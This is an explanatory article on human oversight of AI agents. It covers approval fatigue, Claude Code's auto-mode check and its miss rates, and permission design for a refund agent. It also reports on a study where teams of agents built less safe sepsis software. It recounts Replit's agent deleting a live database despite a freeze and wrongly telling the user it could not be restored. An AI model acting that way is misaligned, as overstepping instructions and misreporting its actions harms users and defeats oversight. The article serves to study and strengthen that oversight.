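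Approvals could also create a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, a tired user's quick approvals could reward plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. Later users would then find it even harder to examine plans closely.

This is a position paper, so it collects other people's findings and doesn't test the whole chain. The evidence for fatigue is better than the evidence for a lasting loss of skill. Part of the evidence for skill loss comes from an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite different from supervising an agent.

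One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that a tired user has to read them too.

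### What users approve, and what they miss

Users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, studied millions of interactions with its products. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

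Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead, moving from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but the data on interruptions don't show how much trouble users catch. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

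Users nearly always approve Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Since most commands are harmless, a careful user would also approve most of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. They may often just prefer a different approach, but the difference suggests that people engage more with one question about the whole task than with many questions about its parts.

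Anthropic also ran a planted-error test. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and some of the decline could be because hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 requests.

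An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so their results aren't a fair measure of what a careful engineer can do. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect which users chose each mode.

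Automated checks also fail. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic's check missed 17%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026 but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

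In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose software builds apps from plain-language instructions. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demo but the data were real, and he lost about 100 hours of work.

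Lemkin was nominally a human in the loop, but his approval requirement was only an instruction in a chat, and the agent still had technical permission to delete the data. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent that needed to change test data could also change live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced three changes: separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit later released the planning-only mode as Plan Mode, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. Separating the databases is the most important change because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

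Under Replit's current published rules, the agent can't modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. It experiments on the development database. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags any database changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a temporary copy, and applies them only after the user approves. A user who deletes a whole live database by mistake has seven days to restore it.

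This replaces many small approvals with one at the point where live data could be lost. It can still fail if the user doesn't read what she approves. For example, if she has renamed a table and doesn't confirm that it was a rename, Replit drops the table's data. The missing data should show up if she tests on the copy.

### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

An organisation can decide in advance which of an agent's actions need a person's approval by considering whether it can undo each action, how many people or systems the action affects, and how sensitive the data are. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. An organisation that upgrades to a more capable model therefore doesn't have to give it wider permissions.

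Anthropic's auto mode does a version of this sorting. The agent may read files freely. It may also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the automated check. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who applies a similar rule by hand. He lets the agent run on all his own coding work but reviews its actions one by one when they affect other teams.

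Only a small share of agent actions may need a person's approval. Anthropic (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and about half were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo. An agent that pays people will take a higher share of irreversible actions.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. The shop logs every action and sorts them as follows:

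| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Who is affected | Data | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order and its delivery record | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Ordinary | Allowed |
| Draft a reply without sending it | Yes | Nobody | Ordinary | Allowed |
| Refund up to €50 to the card that paid | Rarely | One customer | Ordinary | Logged, 2% sampled |
| Refuse a refund | Yes, if someone notices | One customer | Ordinary | Logged, 10% sampled |
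| Refund more than €50 | Rarely | One customer | Ordinary | Held for approval |
| Refund to a different account | Rarely | One customer | Bank details | Held for approval |
| Send a customer's injury report to a manufacturer | No | One customer | Health | Held for approval |
| Refund every buyer of a recalled product | Rarely | Thousands | Ordinary | Held for two approvers |

Small refunds don't need approval because each mistake costs at most €50, although the shop will rarely get that money back. Refusals are easy to reverse, but a wrongly refused customer may shop elsewhere, so the shop checks a larger sample of refusals.

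If a typical day brings 800 small refunds, 120 refusals and 80 held cases, the shop samples 28 files. At five minutes per sampled file and four minutes per held case, the reviews take seven hours and 40 minutes, or one person's working day. If each request required six actions and someone had to approve every action, the shop would need 6,000 approvals a day, which would take almost 17 hours even at ten seconds each.

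The sorting also makes the approver's job easier by raising the share of harmful actions among those she sees. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the shop holds 5% of all actions for approval, including 90% of the harmful ones. About one in 56 held actions is then harmful. The research on visual searches found that people miss fewer errors when errors are more common.

A limit per payment isn't enough. If a fault makes the agent pay every small refund twice, no single payment exceeds €50. The shop normally pays 100 small refunds an hour averaging €30, or €3,000 in total, and the fault doubles that. A cap of €4,000 an hour would stop the agent after about 67 customers, when it had overpaid them by about €2,000 in total. The shop could also hold refunds for two hours before sending them, which would let it cancel the whole batch at no cost, much as Replit's seven days allow a user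 to recover a deleted database.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The report, which Rogelberg (2026) summarises in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cited internal emails and documents. One document listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that the incidents affected many systems or customers.

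Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and the later one no longer mentioned AI. The two accounts may both be true if managers considered a sign-off rule but didn't adopt it. The public evidence doesn't establish that Amazon ever required sign-off.

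Such a rule would be a mediocre way to choose which changes to review, because it depends on who made a change and with which tools. If Amazon's account is right, a rule for AI-written code would have missed the one incident that involved AI. A rule requiring review of changes that could take down the checkout page would cover mistakes from any source. Senior engineers would also run short of time, since one who has an hour a day to approve 50 changes can spend only 72 seconds on each.

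### What the approver needs to see

Suppose the refund agent asks permission to pay back €240 for a coffee machine, with the explanation "arrived broken, full refund due". If the approver sees only that sentence, she can check the arithmetic and little else. But the customer actually wrote that the machine broke after 14 months. To discover the mistake, the approver needs:

- the customer's own message and photos
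- the order, the courier's record and any earlier refunds to the same customer
- the exact payment, including the amount and the receiving account
- the refund policy that the agent applied, with the date of its last update
- the reason the shop held the action, and whether anyone can reverse it afterwards.

The date is there because of cases like Amazon's wiki. An agent can apply an outdated policy without error, and its explanation will sound as reasonable as if the policy were current.

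The screen can also show the agent's explanation, but below the records. The heart-sound trial gives little reason to expect the order alone to matter much. The approver's main advantage over the physicians in that trial is that she has evidence the agent didn't write.

Anthropic found something similar with its automated check, which receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. When the developers added the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the check got worse at detecting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That test was of software, but a fluent explanation can persuade people too.

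For long tasks, the approver could review the plan at the start and then review finished work in batches, such as all the changes to one group of files. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such batches because related actions are easier to judge together. They also warn that developers tend to assume an agent will do what its plan describes, so someone should compare a sample of plans and summaries with the log of what the agent did. Batch review suits only work that the organisation can still reverse, so the shop should require approval for a mass refund before making the first payment.

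### Who owns permissions, logs and the power to stop

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Model risk guidance for US banks offers little help with this because it excludes agentic AI. The shop could assign the three main powers to different people.

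The head of finance is responsible for the agent's permissions. The head of customer service would be a worse choice if her bonus depends on how fast the shop closes requests. Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's permissions into the data it can access, what it may infer from that data, which tools it can use and which actions it may take. The refund agent might be allowed to read a customer's purchases but not to infer from them that she is pregnant. An IT security administrator sets these limits in the software so that the agent can't change them, and gives the agent its own account so that its actions can be distinguished from employees' actions in the log.

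The internal auditor owns the logs, which neither the agent nor the team that runs it can edit. Each record should let the auditor trace a payment back through the decision to the message and policy behind it. If several agents handle a request, the log needs an entry for each handoff.

The shift supervisor controls the stop button and can press it at any hour without asking anyone. Only the head of finance can restart the agent, after someone has found the cause. Making it easier to stop the agent than to restart it is sensible when a false alarm means a few hours of slower service. The button must also halt payments that the agent has already queued. Otherwise the supervisor would have no power over them, just as Michigan's collection unit had none over disputed debts.

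Some stops should happen automatically. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The shop's hourly cap is a similar stop, triggered by the amount of money involved. The shop should also rehearse a stop every few months, partly to find out whether its staff can still process 1,000 refunds by hand, because the supervisor will hesitate to stop the agent if they can't.

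### Teams of agents

Dividing work among several agents creates a problem familiar from human organisations, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility: each member assumes that the overall result is someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight coding agents, all running on Anthropic's models.

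In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for software that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams of agents than for software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two older models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

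The researchers then tried organising the teams in different ways. The table shows how much higher the percentage of sepsis cases caught was under each arrangement than with an ordinary team, in percentage points averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points |
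| Team with a designated safety lead | 26 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished software and let it change any file, whoever had written it. Having the agents review each other's work didn't close the gap. Neither did telling every coder it was personally responsible, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

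Part of the reason, according to the session transcripts, is that agents in ordinary teams tested the complete software less often, so they found fewer of its dangerous mistakes, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. A lead with authority over every file had a reason to test the whole system and the power to repair it.

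The results were less clear in a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The gap was 3 to 17 points, and a lead alone helped inconsistently. A lead with a specification brought the teams within a few points of a single agent for all but one model.

The safety lead was an AI agent, so the study doesn't show that naming a person would have the same effect. Catching more sepsis cases also cost more, which a hospital might not accept. But if the refund shop gives one agent the customer's message, another the photos and a third the payment, the study is a good reason not to rely on the agents to check each other. One agent should check the whole case before any money goes out. The head of finance would still have to set that agent's permissions, and the auditor should sample its actions more heavily than the others', because it can change every other agent's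 work and so can do the most damage.
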